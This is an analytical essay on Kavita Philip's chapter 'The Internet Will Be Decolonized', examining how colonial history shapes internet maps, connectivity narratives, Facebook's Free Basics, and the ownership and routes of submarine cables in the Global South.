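# Kavita Philip's "The Internet Will Be Decolonized" and its critique of universal connectivity

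## The essay, its author and what its title claims

"The Internet Will Be Decolonized" is an essay by Kavita Philip, a historian of science and technology, about how colonial history shaped the internet. It is chapter 4 of *Your Computer Is on Fire* (2021), an MIT Press collection that Philip edited with Thomas S. Mullaney, Benjamin Peters and Mar Hicks. Philip argues against the connectivity narrative, in which linking everyone to one network brings progress to all. This story usually comes from technology companies. She holds that the network and the stories people tell about it shape each other, and that both continue colonial patterns.

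Philip received her doctorate in science and technology studies from Cornell University in 1996. She began her career at Georgia Tech, where she founded a project on science, technology and race, and later taught history at the University of California, Irvine. She is now a professor of English at the University of British Columbia (UBC) and holds its President's Excellence Chair in Network Cultures, according to UBC's page on her appointment. Her book *Civilizing Natures* (2004) grew out of work on environmental knowledge in British India, and she has since written about information technology in India after independence. She therefore studied empire before she studied the internet, which helps to explain the questions she asks about it.

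Philip (2021) gave a lecture on piracy and postcolonialism, *Studies In Unauthorized Reproduction*, for the Berkeley Center for New Media. In May 2026 her UBC profile page, *Kavita Philip*, still listed a further book by her, with the same title, as forthcoming from MIT Press.

### The book around the essay

*Your Computer Is on Fire* came out of two conferences at Stanford University and one at the Computer History Museum. In his introduction, Mullaney, a historian at Stanford, gives the fire in the title three meanings, one for each part of the book. The first is heat, because computers are physical machines that burn energy and depend on the physical labor of cable layers, miners, content moderators and repair technicians. The second is an emergency, because the biases of the people who build systems become fixed in software, where outsiders can hardly see or contest them. The third is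 that fire spreads in directions nobody can forecast well.

Philip's chapter is in the part about heat, "Nothing Is Virtual". Nearby chapters also question reassuring terms. Nathan Ensmenger treats the cloud as a factory, and Sarah T. Roberts finds human workers behind supposedly automated systems. In the chapter just before Philip's, Peters compares ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, with the Soviet OGAS project and Chile's Cybersyn. He concludes that networks have grown by becoming embedded in hierarchies of power, not by bypassing them. Philip's essay can be read as extending this argument to a worldwide network, which would be expected to become embedded in the hierarchy that empire left behind.

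The fullest published summary of Philip's argument is in *Burn It All*, Zachary Loeb's long review of the collection for the journal *boundary 2*. Philip argues that the internet is both a material thing and a set of stories, many of which present it as a liberator. She writes that "the infrastructural internet, and our cultural stories about it, are mutually constitutive", meaning that each makes the other. Colonial habits of dominance and control persist through both.

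"Mutually constitutive" is a stronger claim than it may look. It does not just mean that advertising exaggerates what cables do. Suppose that a company pictures some region as empty of technology. It builds a service there on its own terms, for people it takes to be beginners, and the local expertise that it never looked for stays out of sight. The sign-up figures then seem to prove that the region was empty and that connection had to come from outside. Here the picture has helped to produce the infrastructure, which in turn supplies the evidence for the picture. (The case is invented, but it has the shape that the thesis requires.)

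Philip draws on the maps and metaphors through which people imagine the internet, the history of submarine cables and the labour behind them, and the record of technology in India and elsewhere in the Global South (the mostly once-colonized or poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific). Philip argues that these images and the physical network shape each other. To support this, Philip needs evidence that stories about the internet influenced decisions about cables and services, and that existing cable routes shaped those stories. Philip also needs a way to distinguish a colonial pattern from an ordinary commercial one, because a firm seeking only profit will also favour rich cities, even where empire played no part.

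### Prediction, demand or description

Mullaney required every chapter title to be a flat declaration of fact, as in "The Cloud Is a Factory" and "Sexism Is a Feature, Not a Bug". He thought critics of technology had hedged too often with phrases such as "can be thought of as", which left readers unsure whether the author meant it.

Philip's title follows the rule in an unusual way. Most of the other titles are in the present tense, so a reader can compare them with the world as it is. Hers is about the future, so it cannot yet be checked in this way. The only other title about the future is Sreela Sarkar's "Skills Will Not Set You Free", which is a denial. Philip's title also does not specify who or what will decolonize the internet.

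If the title is read as a forecast, it fits badly with Philip's afterword in the same book, where she commends the contributors for choosing "complex, contradictory, contingent explanations over just-so stories". A promise that the internet is bound to shed its colonial inheritance would also be a just-so story, like the connectivity narrative but with a different happy ending.

The title is more plausible as a description of something already under way. Whose Knowledge?, a campaign about whose knowledge appears online, puts the Global South's share of the world's internet users at 75 percent in its essay *Decolonizing the Internet by Decolonizing Ourselves*. Scholars have also taken up the word. In *Decolonising the Internet*, Iliadis, Siapera and Lokot (2023) introduced a journal issue drawn from the 2022 Association of Internet Researchers conference, whose theme was decolonization. For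 a doctoral thesis, Zamurd Butt (2023) spent five years observing internet governance meetings and following youth activists from Africa and feminist activists from South Asia through them. Butt examines how different forms of access to such meetings both help and limit a decolonizing politics. People are trying to decolonize the internet, but having most of its users doesn't mean the Global South has most of its owners or rule-makers, and a conference theme doesn't change the physical infrastructure.

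The title is probably best read as a demand. Mullaney calls the whole book "a call to arms", and people often phrase demands as predictions, as strikers do when they say they will win. On this reading, the title also makes the modest factual claim that the present arrangement has a history and so need not be permanent. Loeb finds the same point throughout the collection, that computing did not have to turn out as it did.

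### What it would mean to decolonize a network

Decolonizing, in the narrow sense, means ending colonial rule. In the wider sense that Philip's title requires, it means undoing the ownership, habits and ways of knowing that colonial rule left behind. Decolonizing a network could mean several things, and a person could want one without the others.

The most tangible complaint is about ownership. In the Mozilla Foundation's *New research proposed undersea cables in Africa exemplify digital colonialism*, the researcher Abeba Birhane objects that Western private corporations build and own Africa's internet infrastructure, with little participation from Africans. Her co-researcher Esther Mwema wants Africans to control their own technological future. Whose Knowledge? objects instead to who writes what people read online. It cites Wikipedia, where it says mostly white men from western Europe and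 North America produce the public knowledge and about one editor in ten identifies as female. Changing who owns the cables and recruiting new editors in cities such as Nairobi or Lima would therefore address separate problems.

Others focus on self-government. In *Prolegomenon to the Decolonization of Internet Governance*, Ali (2018) wants internet governance, which sets the network's standards, names and rules, to be done "of, by and for" the Global South, with reparations for the lasting effects of colonialism. He distinguishes this sharply from inclusion, which he thinks gives poorer countries a seat in a system the North designed without changing that system. He also suspects that "multi-stakeholder" forums, where governments, companies and civil groups all take part, help to mask the North's dominance.

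Ali's argument for this conclusion has a weakness, which he partly acknowledges. He argues that internet governance is a product of modernity and is "thereby also necessarily colonial". But in a footnote he grants that not everything modern is colonial, since otherwise decolonial theory, which is also modern, would be colonial too. He therefore has to show that internet governance in particular is colonial. He tries to do so mainly through close readings of Laura DeNardis and Milton Mueller, two leading writers on the subject. He says little about who controls the internet's critical resources or sets its technical standards, although such evidence would support his case better than two scholars' assumptions.

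In *Governable Stacks against Digital Colonialism*, Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, works at a smaller scale. He draws on the practice of anticolonial movements, above all Gandhi's, who spun his own cloth to resist the British textile monopoly. Gandhi believed that an empire could not govern people who supplied and governed themselves. Protest without that daily work, he wrote, "will be like a paralysed hand attempting to lift a spoon". Schneider thinks online movements protest without doing this work. Social media platforms reward posts that spread and offer few tools for making group decisions or holding leaders to account. Users may be able to delete their own data, but only the company can build products from everyone's combined data. Schneider's "governable stacks" are technologies that the communities using them can run themselves.

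Schneider takes seriously an objection from within his own tradition. Stefano Harney and Fred Moten, two theorists of Black radical politics, regard governance as a form of domination that takes little effort, because it gets people to manage themselves on behalf of those above them. Schneider answers that even the communities Harney and Moten admire, the maroons who escaped slavery and lived beyond its reach, had to plan together, which is already a kind of self-government. This is a fair answer, but his own example raises a harder difficulty. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, has posed at a spinning wheel and promoted homespun cloth while shutting down boards that gave artisans a voice in policy. The tool and the symbol can outlast the self-rule they stood for, and a government in the Global South can be what strips them of that meaning. This matters for Ali's formula too, since governance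 "by" the Global South might mean governance by its ministries.

If Philip is right that infrastructure and stories make each other, none of these changes would be enough on its own. New owners who kept the old picture of who is advanced and who is backward would presumably keep building infrastructure to fit it.

### The objection that decolonization is not a metaphor

Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang objected to such uses of the word in their 2012 essay "Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor". They argued that in settler colonies such as the United States, where the colonizers stayed, decolonization means returning land to Indigenous peoples. Using the word for a revised syllabus or a fairer institution, they argued, can let settlers feel absolved while they keep the land. Philip's essay promises to decolonize the internet, so it is clearly open to this objection.

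The most convincing reply concedes a good deal. Schneider cites the phrase with approval and takes it as a warning that calling something colonial is "a call to conflict", which nobody should issue lightly. He also cites the historian Frederick Cooper's caution against leaping straight from military conquest to data extraction. But the internet also consists of property. Cables, landing stations and data centres have owners, earn revenue and occupy somebody's land, and their ownership can be transferred as literally as a railway's. Besides, decolonization in India and much of Africa chiefly meant a transfer of government, which was also literal.

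The reply works for ownership and self-government but less well for knowledge, where the change might stop at what people write and read. Philip's thesis that stories affect what gets built helps somewhat here. But it also supports Tuck and Yang's objection, because a new story that leaves the infrastructure alone is the kind of substitute they criticized.

### How reviewers received it

Reviewers liked the book. Loeb called it essential. Kneese (2021), whose *Los Angeles Review of Books* review is titled *Chasing White Supremacy into Tech's Lairs*, described it as the book that "tech critics and organizers have been waiting for". VentureBeat's *Your Computer Is on Fire draws on tech history to critique AI* recommended it to people who deploy AI, and the National Humanities Center's *Your Computer Is on Fire* lists it among *Strategy+Business* magazine's best business books of 2021. Kimberlyn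 Harrison, who reviewed it for scholars of rhetoric, praised its global scope.

Reviewers say very little about Philip's chapter. Loeb gives it one approving sentence, VentureBeat mentions its subject in passing, and Harrison discusses other chapters. Kneese quotes Philip on the power of language to upset "one's most cherished design principles", but does not discuss her argument about cables and colonies. Kneese also commends the book's authors for preferring case studies to broad declarations, praise that fits Philip's essay a little awkwardly because its title is a broad declaration. The good reviews are therefore weak evidence that her argument is sound. The 2021 collection also has no dissenters to test it, and no section for optimists. Loeb recalls that *The Computer Age*, an optimistic MIT Press collection from 1979, did include a critic, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, but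 confined him to a section for critiques and followed him with two rebuttals.

In BookWyrm's *Review of 'Your Computer Is on Fire' on 'Goodreads'*, one unnamed reader gave the book three stars and wrote, "Much handwringing, few solutions." But according to the blurb that the New Books Network carries, every essay "proposes paths for action". The complaint is somewhat unfair to the book as a whole, since Hicks, for one, tells people to support workers, vote for regulation and join protests. It applies better to Philip's chapter, at least as Loeb summarizes it, because he describes a diagnosis and mentions no proposal for who should own the cables or write the rules.

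## How maps and metaphors present the internet

Philip's diagnosis depends on rejecting the idea that technology is neutral. On that view, a cable or a program is a tool that people can use well or badly, and any blame belongs to the user. Loeb describes the view as comfortable because it lets people condemn Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, and still hope that computing will set everyone free once better people run it. If Philip is right, better people would not be enough, because past decisions about whom a network serves are built into it. Causevic and Sengupta (2020), in *Whose Knowledge Is Online?*, quote her asking whether people are prepared to rethink technology or will "naively recirculate the forms of technology given to us".

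Philip's argument requires only that a design can favour some people even if its makers intend no harm, and that neutral-sounding words make this harder to notice. Mullaney and colleagues similarly warn against "sanitized, deodorized, and neutralized vocabularies". Maps are a good test of Philip's claim because a map can mislead even when all its figures are correct.

### What a traffic map measures

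In *Dark Continents* (1999), Terry Harpold compared maps of internet traffic with nineteenth-century maps of Africa. Philip's thesis requires this kind of argument about maps, and Harpold makes it in detail.

His main examples are images that Kenneth Cox, Stephen Eick and Taosong He published in 1996. They show traffic between fifty countries during two hours in the first week of February 1993. Each country has a box at its capital, and the box's size and colour depend on how many packets (small units of data) the country sent. Arcs join the boxes, and they are higher and redder where traffic is heavier. A few arcs come down in Pretoria, but the rest of Africa is almost entirely dark against the black background.

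Cox and his colleagues counted only traffic that crossed one American network, the NSFNET/ANSnet backbone, so messages that travelled some other way don't appear. Paul Edwards's chapter in the same book as Philip's discusses African uses of FidoNet, which passed messages between computers over ordinary telephone calls. People could have used FidoNet heavily without their messages appearing on this map. The images also show totals for whole countries, not traffic per person. One of them fills each country with a single colour, so a university with a fast connection and a village without a telephone within it look the same.

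Harpold thinks the black background was probably a technical choice, since the researchers were designing for computer screens. But he argues that it makes places with no recorded traffic look dark and therefore empty. Because the colour extends to the border, the whole nation seems empty, rather than just lacking network connections.

Harpold then turns to how people have treated empty places on maps. The novelist Joseph Conrad recalled that as a boy he put his finger on the blank centre of a map of Africa and announced that he would go there. A map printed in Philadelphia in 1859 labels that region "UNKNOWN INTERIOR". The mapmaker presumably knew the region had rivers and hills, and meant only that no European had seen and described them. Europeans nonetheless treated the gap as something to fill with trade routes, railways and borders. Harpold argues that the internet maps revive this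 geographic imaginary, a shared picture of the world's places that guides what people expect of them. A viewer who sees Africa as a void is likely to expect technology to arrive there from outside, and to see whoever brings it as a benefactor.

One weakness in the comparison is that the 1859 map was blank where the mapmaker lacked information, while the darkness on the 1993 map reflected measured traffic. African countries did send very little over that backbone, and a map that hid this would be worse. Harpold's objection must therefore be to what viewers conclude from accurate data, for instance that Africans have no technical knowledge worth asking about. A close reading of the images makes it plausible that viewers draw such conclusions, but only evidence about actual viewers could show that they do.

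Harpold accepts that every flat map distorts. The Mercator projection, designed in the sixteenth century, lets a sailor plot a constant compass bearing as a straight line. It also makes North America look larger than Africa, though it is only about 80 percent as large. Critics of the projection argue that it stayed popular in the West long after most of its readers had stopped plotting courses at sea, partly because it flatters Europe and its settler colonies. This could be true even if nobody designed it for that purpose. It is non-neutral in the weaker sense, where the bias lies in which useful distortion people choose to keep.

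### Facebook's ten million friendships

In December 2010 Paul Butler, an intern at Facebook, sampled ten million friendships and drew arcs between the cities where the friends had last logged in. The result looks like a glowing map of the world, although Butler drew no coastlines or borders. In *Zuckerberg's Favorite Map*, Ethan Zuckerman examined what the map leaves out. The analysis is his, not Philip's, and he had campaigned against some of Facebook's plans, but it adds figures to the argument about maps.

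Butler presented the image as proof of Facebook's power to connect people "even across oceans and borders". Zuckerman worked with Johan Ugander, a researcher then at Facebook, whose queries suggested that only about 12 percent of friendships on the site cross a national border. If Butler's sample was typical, about 1.2 million of his ten million pairs were international. An earlier study put the international share at 16 percent, which would mean 1.6 million pairs, but Zuckerman thinks it miscounted ties between the United States and Canada.

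The picture gives the opposite impression because long lines take up more room than short ones. Suppose, using invented distances, that friends in the same country live 100 kilometres apart on average and friends in different countries 3,000 kilometres apart. If every friendship is drawn as a line of equal thickness, the domestic lines add up to 880 million kilometres and the international ones to 3,600 million. The 12 percent of friendships that cross borders make up about 80 percent of the total line length on the map. Butler's shading would change that share, but any map of this type exaggerates distant ties.

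Zuckerman and Ugander found that the international ties were related to the import and export of labour. Many connect migrant workers, such as Filipina maids in Saudi Arabia and Pakistani builders in the United Arab Emirates, to the people they left behind, rather than connecting strangers from different cultures. The apparent picture of a global community therefore partly shows migration for work.

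The dark areas also have different causes. Central Australia is dark because few people live there, and Congo because it lacks electricity and networks. China is dark because its government blocks Facebook, and Russia because Russians prefer local rivals such as VKontakte. A Russian can therefore spend all day online and still live in a dark area of the map. The connectivity narrative depends on darkness meaning that people lack a connection, which is true only in places like Congo.

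Zuckerberg opened a 2013 paper, "Is Connectivity a Human Right?", with Butler's image. The paper argued that developing countries must not miss the move to a knowledge economy. When he posted a new version of the image in June 2017 to mark two billion users, he wrote, "The world is a little brighter now," presenting the growth of one company's customer base as light spreading over the earth.

Zuckerman describes an older case in which such a picture clearly affected what was built. In the nineteenth century, land agents met immigrants at American docks with railway maps showing neat rows of towns with European names. Settlers who got off the train at Belgrade, Nebraska, found one house. The railways owned half the land beside their tracks and paid for construction by selling it, so maps of nonexistent towns helped to fund the track. The land that settlers took to be empty already had owners.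 Thorat (2021), in *Digital Infrastructures and Technoutopian Fantasies*, describes how the Kansas Pacific Railroad acquired land in the Delaware and Pottawatomie reservations at severely undervalued prices, and how its promoters planned to sell some of it and borrow against the rest.

This is close to the loop Philip describes, in which a picture leads people to build infrastructure that then makes the picture look true. The evidence about Facebook is weaker. Zuckerberg's use of the image shows how he presented his plans, but Facebook had good commercial reasons to want more users even without the map. Zuckerman suggests that Zuckerberg wants to colour in the whole map, but admits that this is speculation.

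An arc also doesn't show what people say over the connection. When Myanmar came online, Facebook became its dominant service, and millions of Burmese users cheered on the state's violence against the Rohingya minority. As many as 900,000 Rohingya fled. Refugees who reached Bangladesh messaged their families, and Zuckerman points out that each message added another bright arc to the map.

### A series of tubes

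One remedy for glowing maps might be to look at the actual equipment. In 2006 the American senator Ted Stevens was mocked for calling the internet "a series of tubes". The Nation's *Who Owns the Internet?* defends the phrase as about as accurate as such a short description could be. Most traffic that crosses an ocean does pass through narrow cables on the seabed, not satellites. Starosielski (2015), in *The Undersea Network That Connects the World*, puts the cables' share at 99 percent of transoceanic digital communications.

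The journalist Andrew Blum went looking for these places. He divides the internet into three overlapping realms in a passage that The Marginalian (2012) reproduces. The logical realm is how the signals travel, which most people leave to engineers. The physical realm is the machines and wires, and the geographic realm is the places the signals reach. He writes that anyone can see and touch the machines and the places, though they are mostly hidden.

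Some critics think that showing people the internet's physical equipment is itself a political act. In *Technological Cartographies*, Varon uses cables, servers, minerals and toxic waste to attack the "magical narrative of 'the cloud'", which makes the internet seem to exist nowhere. Philip presumably has some sympathy with this. But if infrastructure and stories make each other, discarding the cloud metaphor does not remove the colonial story, because people can tell that story about cables just as well.

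If the internet is a set of tubes, a region with few of them seems to have a plumbing problem. A tube carries something from a place that has it to a place that lacks it, so the obvious answer is for someone with money to lay more. The metaphor leaves out who will own the tubes and what people at the far end already know and might want to send back. Even an accurate map of seabed cables can show the same bright North and dark South as the traffic images of 1993.

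Policy documents can also neglect inequality and its history, even when they focus on the internet's physical infrastructure. Thorat discusses a UNESCO report on the digital divide, the gap between people with and without internet access. Its five recommendations mostly concern infrastructure and government technology policy, including a mix of satellites, fibre-optic cable and wireless. Thorat objects that reports like this one treat gender, race and class as secondary and seldom mention colonial history. The hope is that better equipment will resolve inequality without anyone having to discuss it.

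The objection doesn't apply to Varon's version, because she includes labour, power relations and the decisions behind the equipment. An interest in cables is therefore compatible with Philip's critique, as long as it also covers who decided where the cables should go.

### Free Basics and the Indian ban

The connectivity narrative had an unusually public test in India. Facebook's Internet.org project, partly rebranded as Free Basics, used zero-rating, which lets users visit chosen websites without paying for data. Phone companies carried a limited set of sites on jobs, health and news, and always Facebook itself. Facebook reasoned that many people owned smartphones but couldn't afford data, so free data would light up the dark parts of the map. "Who could possibly be against this?" Zuckerberg asked in *The Times of India*.

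Facebook's Free Basics gave people a small selection of the web, which Facebook controlled. The heads of internet rights organizations in 31 countries signed an open letter protesting it. In February 2016 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India barred operators from charging different prices for data according to its content, which ruled out Free Basics. Zuckerman explains the regulators' objection as one of net neutrality, the principle that a network should treat all content alike.

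Thorat finds colonial themes throughout Facebook's campaign, which ran from 2014 to 2016. She writes that it presented India as technologically primitive, as a new frontier and as a source of spiritual renewal, since Zuckerberg said a 2008 trip there had restored his sense of purpose. She also cites the scholar Deepika Bahri, who compared Facebook's partnerships with "local elites and vested interests" to the way colonial powers intervened. Zuckerberg's story is weak evidence, because many tourists describe similar experiences. The design of the service is stronger evidence, because Facebook offered poor people a reduced internet, decided which other services could join it, and counted its own among the essentials.

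Philip's critics could answer that none of this needs the word "colonial". The Indian rule applied to Indian operators too, and Facebook's partner, Reliance, was Indian. The same package from a domestic company would have raised the same objection, which a lawyer can make on net neutrality grounds alone. This is a serious criticism, and colonial history does explain the campaign better than the harm. It helps explain why Facebook presented a commercial product as a gift, and why many Indians recognized the tone.

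The outcome also contradicts the picture of a dark place waiting for light. India had regulators, campaigners and a technically informed public who understood the offer and turned it down, which a colony could not have done. But the ban did not make data affordable for the people Facebook said it wanted to help, and some of them might have preferred a few free sites to none.

Outsiders had trouble finding out where Facebook offered Free Basics. In NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics*, the researcher Toussaint Nothias recalls spending months checking country by country through a VPN, software that makes a computer seem to be somewhere else, though the company could have told him in minutes. Facebook had publicized a map of its users' friendships around the world, but a list of the countries with Free Basics was harder to get.

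### Fast internet and jobs in Africa

Free Basics is easy to criticize because it offered so little of the internet. The economists Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied a stronger case for connection in "The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa" (2019). In the late 2000s and early 2010s, new submarine cables from Europe reached African countries at different times. When a cable landed, towns already on a country's overland cable network got much faster internet, but other towns did not. Hjort and Poulsen compared how employment changed in the two groups before and after the landing, using three datasets covering twelve countries.

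Employment rose by about 7 percent in one group of household surveys and about 13 percent in another, relative to the unconnected places. In a town where 60 adults in 100 had work, that would mean roughly 64 or 68. The gains were mostly in skilled occupations, but less educated workers benefited too, and there was little sign that jobs had just moved from one place to another. The method depends on the assumption that connected and unconnected towns would have followed similar paths without the cables, which is open to question because overland networks tend to link places that already have good prospects. Still, because the cables arrived at different times, this is much better evidence than a simple comparison of the two groups of towns.

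The study found that cables brought work to people who needed it, which refutes the view that the connectivity narrative is just a cover for exploitation. A critique that leaves no room for this benefit isn't worth much. Zamurd Butt questions the "access consensus", her term for the general agreement that more access is good, but on this evidence the consensus is right about something important.

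But the benefits narrow Philip's claim without refuting it, because it is about dominance and control, which employment rates don't measure. A colonial railway could create jobs along the line while its owners abroad set the fares and took the profits. The study also doesn't support the picture of an empty continent, since the gains came where overland networks already existed. It doesn't vindicate Free Basics either, because the new cables brought faster access to the whole internet, not to a short list of approved sites.

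If harm confirms Philip's colonial reading of the internet and benefit is compatible with it, the reading seems impossible to disprove. To avoid this, her claim has to be about something that can turn out either way, such as who owns a network, who sets its prices, and whether the people it serves can refuse the terms, as they could in India in 2016.

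## Cables, labour and the history of technology in India and the Global South

The record of cable ownership goes back to the telegraph. The first international submarine telegraph cable opened between England and France in 1850. British firms had started early and could borrow easily, so they built most of the network that followed. *Digital Chokepoints* (Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache, 2026), which covers 1,773 international cable systems from 1850 to 2025, estimates that 65 percent of telegraph messages in 1900 travelled over British-controlled cables.

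### From the telegraph to fibre-optic cable

Singapore has been a cable site for more than 150 years. By 1870 a telegraph cable joined it to Penang, another British settlement, and the line ran on to Madras (now Chennai) in India. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) places it in the All Red Line, the telegraph network that linked Britain's colonies. In 2023 Singapore had 26 cable landings at three sites, and it plans to double the number of sites within a decade.

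The telegraph helped Britain govern by letting officials quickly direct colonial administrators and put down distant rebellions, according to a Lawfare piece on Samanth Subramanian's book about undersea cables. A typical transatlantic cable in the 1890s carried only about 40 words a minute, which suited officials and merchants with brief, valuable messages but left little room for anyone else. A modern cable can carry millions of video calls at once, so the descendants of people whom Britain governed by telegraph can now use undersea cables to argue, organize and trade. Any argument that reasons from the telegraph to the internet has to allow for this difference.

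Fibre-optic cables still often follow the telegraph routes. ROTEL's *Impacts of the Telegraph*, a textbook chapter that draws on Starosielski's work, attributes this to the difficulty of first securing the rights to lay a cable. A company needs permission to cross beaches and seabed, as well as a station on shore. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new landing site costs $10 million in permits and building work while an existing one costs $2 million. Each company that picks the cheaper site brings equipment and trained staff, which makes the site more attractive to the next company. Economists call this path dependence, and it means a colonial decision can shape today's network even if nobody now shares the colonial aim.

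Some of the cable companies also lasted. Britain's Eastern Telegraph Company became part of Cable & Wireless, and Vodafone bought one of that firm's successors, Cable & Wireless Worldwide, in 2012. *Beneath the Waves* (Sick, 2025) finds that a small group of national telecoms companies "closely connected to imperialism" historically dominated the cable market. But their dominance has weakened over the past two decades, which counts against any account in which the same owners stay in control.

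Geography, rather than empire, could explain why internet cables follow old telegraph routes. Porcellacchia and colleagues found that internet traffic concentrates in the same narrow seas that ships have used for centuries. Their model of the 2023 network puts 25 percent of global data traffic on 44 cables in the English Channel and the other approaches to Britain, and nearly 10 percent on 29 cables around Singapore and the Strait of Malacca. Telegraph cables, merchant ships and navies may all have followed the same coastlines, so the telegraph and internet maps could match even if the old network had no influence on the new one.

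### The people behind the cables

Colonial history is plainer in how cables were made than in their routes. Bare copper wire loses its current in seawater, so telegraph engineers coated it with gutta-percha, a waterproof natural latex from trees in Malaya. Lawfare points out that control of Malaya gave Britain a distinct advantage in building cables. Making the cable from Singapore to Madras therefore depended on colonial land and labour.

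In Fiji, remains of colonial labour lie close to new internet infrastructure. Data & Society's *Confronting Data Centers, Deep-Sea Cables, and Colonial Legacies in the South Pacific* describes a marker for a subsea cable on Natadola beach, where a golf resort has kept the narrow railway tracks that carried sugar cane. Britain supplied Fiji's plantations with indentured workers from India, whose contracts bound them to an employer for years. The same system moved more than 1.6 million Indians to plantations across the empire. The tracks are near the cable, but that doesn't show that the sugar industry determined where the cable landed, because Fiji lies between Australia and North America and a cable company might want to land there anyway.

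The work on later cables is harder to see. Starosielski argues in *Short Circuiting Discursive Infrastructure* that most stories about undersea cables either celebrate a new connection or report a broken one, and leave out the enormous effort of keeping cables working in between. Taylor, in *The legacy of undersea cables*, puts the world's undersea fibre-optic cable at about 1.2 million kilometres. Porcellacchia and colleagues count only about 70 ships that can repair it, about 20 of which specialize in repairs. On average, there is one specialist ship for about every 60,000 kilometres of cable.

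Cable breaks disrupt some countries more than others. High-speed internet first reached sub-Saharan Africa in 2001, through a cable system that includes SAT-3, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In 2020 SAT-3 and another cable, WACS, failed at the same time, and tens of millions of people across West and Southern Africa lost service. Losing two cables would have little effect on a country with sixty, like Britain. If repair crews also reached rich countries sooner after comparable breaks, that would be better evidence of an inherited hierarchy than any resemblance between maps.

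The introduction to the book by Mullaney and colleagues points out that many of the workers behind "virtual" life, including cable layers, come from marginalized classes, races and genders. This widens Philip's subject, because if technology consists partly of labour, the Global South has been helping to build the network since the first gutta-percha left Malaya, and it is wrong to picture the region, past or present, as waiting for others to connect it.

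### India as a maker of technology

With Lilly Irani and Paul Dourish, Philip developed postcolonial computing, an approach that studies how technology design carries assumptions from colonial and development history. Prieto-Ñañez's *Postcolonial Histories of Computing* (2016) contrasts this approach with older histories, which described the spread of technology as adoption, in which the West invents something and other countries take it up or fail to. Philip and her colleagues prefer the term translation, because people change a technology as they take it up, and ideas travel in several directions.

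The introduction to *Your Computer Is on Fire*, rather than Philip, offers a good example in T9, the system for typing words on a phone's number keys. North Americans invented it, but its first active users were Koreans writing in the Hangul alphabet. When the book came out, many phones running M-Pesa, an African mobile-money service, still used T9. A history that covered only T9's inventors would miss most of what people did with it.

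Philip took up related questions in two articles before the 2021 chapter. "Telling Histories of the Future" (2016) is about how people have imagined Indian science and technology. In her 2005 article on the "pirate function", she examines who counts as a technological author. She adapted the term from the philosopher Michel Foucault's "author function", the idea that authorship is a status a society grants to some writers and not to others. For instance, two engineers might both copy and improve a circuit, but one might get a patent and the other a reputation for piracy.

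A region's reputation affects who gets to design networks there. If investors regard Indian engineers as skilled copyists, they will hire them to maintain systems that others designed. The engineers will then have years of maintenance and little design on their employment records.

India's history also limits how much a critic can blame on foreigners. *From telegraph to fibre optics* traces Indian communications from the nineteenth-century telegraph through late twentieth-century telecoms to today's fibre-optic networks, and argues that they have made possible "a new architecture of rule". Bhat interviewed and observed people in the city of Ambikapur and nearly fifty villages in the state of Chhattisgarh, and argues that digital networks now reinforce a centralized Hindu nationalism. If so, a technique of central control outlived the empire that introduced it. This fits Philip's emphasis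 on dominance and control, except that elected Indian politicians now hold that control.

In her chapter of the same book, Sreela Sarkar studied a computer skills course in Seelampur, near New Delhi. She concluded, in a passage that Loeb quotes, that globalization through information technology has "further heightened divisions of class, caste, gender, religion". Caste is far older than British rule, though colonial government may have changed how it worked, and it would remain if foreign companies left India.

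### How a story can produce its own evidence

The railway maps used to sell imaginary towns in Nebraska are an example of the kind of loop Philip means by "mutually constitutive", but they served one industry's sales campaign. Prieto-Ñañez describes a case from computing.

In the early 1980s a network of electronic parts businesses in Colombia produced a prototype for a national personal computer. Colombian computer engineers who had trained in the United States were sceptical, and by Prieto-Ñañez's account their scepticism doomed the project. He links it to a colonial way of thinking that cast local production as traditional and rudimentary. Colombia was then left without a computer of its own, which a later observer could easily take as proof that Colombians were unable to make one. (That last step is an inference from his account.)

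The engineers' scepticism about local production may have been justified. Colombia was a small market, and a national computer might have cost more than an imported one and worked less well. Prieto-Ñañez also mentions Taiwan, where people tinkering with microcomputers in the same years, sometimes copying them illegally, helped a manufacturing industry emerge. This example shows that such scepticism could be badly mistaken, but Taiwan's economy differed from Colombia's in too many ways to settle what would have happened in Bogotá. The example also suggests why the label "pirate" matters, since some of Taiwan's copyists were learning to be manufacturers.

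The loop is harder to demonstrate for cables, because a company can choose where to build by forecasting demand. According to Sick, Google and Facebook have no business where people can't reach their services, so better cables in Africa and parts of Asia would bring them users. Such forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If a company estimates demand from its present users, it will send the next cable to a place that already has one, gain customers there, and conclude that the forecast was right. Poorly connected places would lose out each time, even if nobody held a colonial picture of them. Philip's thesis needs further evidence, such as a company underestimating demand in Lagos by more than it does in an equally poor and badly connected European city.

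### Who owns the cables now

In "Undersea Cables in Africa: The New Frontiers of Digital Colonialism" (2024), Esther Mwema and Abeba Birhane criticize today's cable owners as colonial. They examine Equiano, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and 2Africa, led by Facebook's parent company Meta. According to the Mozilla Foundation, they accuse both companies of monopolizing infrastructure, appropriating local language and following the routes of the transatlantic slave trade, while presenting the projects as innovation and altruism.

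In June 2019, Google announced Equiano, a cable between Portugal and South Africa. Thorat, in *Infrastructural Sovereignty in the Black Atlantic*, notes that it is named after an eighteenth-century Black man who was sold into the slave trade and later bought his freedom. Google presumably meant to honour him, but it gave company property the name of a man who had himself been treated as property. The charge that the cable follows slave-trade routes is weaker. The routes overlap only partly, because slave ships crossed the Atlantic to the Americas, whereas the cable runs along the African coast to Europe.

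Mwema also misdates her historical evidence. In RESET's interview *Beneath the Surface*, she refers to maps from the 1730s that show a telegraph cable around Africa, and elsewhere she calls eighteenth-century telegraph maps "near-identical" to those of big tech's cables. No such cable could have existed in the 1730s, over a century before the first one crossed the English Channel. The maps probably date from the later nineteenth century, and the comparison might still hold with the date corrected. But the likeness alone is weak evidence, because any cable around Africa has to follow the shape of the continent.

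The ownership complaint has more force, though it fits Equiano better than 2Africa. Meta shares 2Africa, which encircles the continent, with several telecoms companies, including South Africa's MTN, Telecom Egypt and Vodafone. Because African companies own part of the cable, "monopoly" is too strong a word for it. Meta has since announced a larger project, Project Waterworth (2025). IE University's *The Brief 012* describes it as a 50,000-kilometre cable linking the United States with India, South Africa, Brazil and other countries, which would make it the longest ever built.

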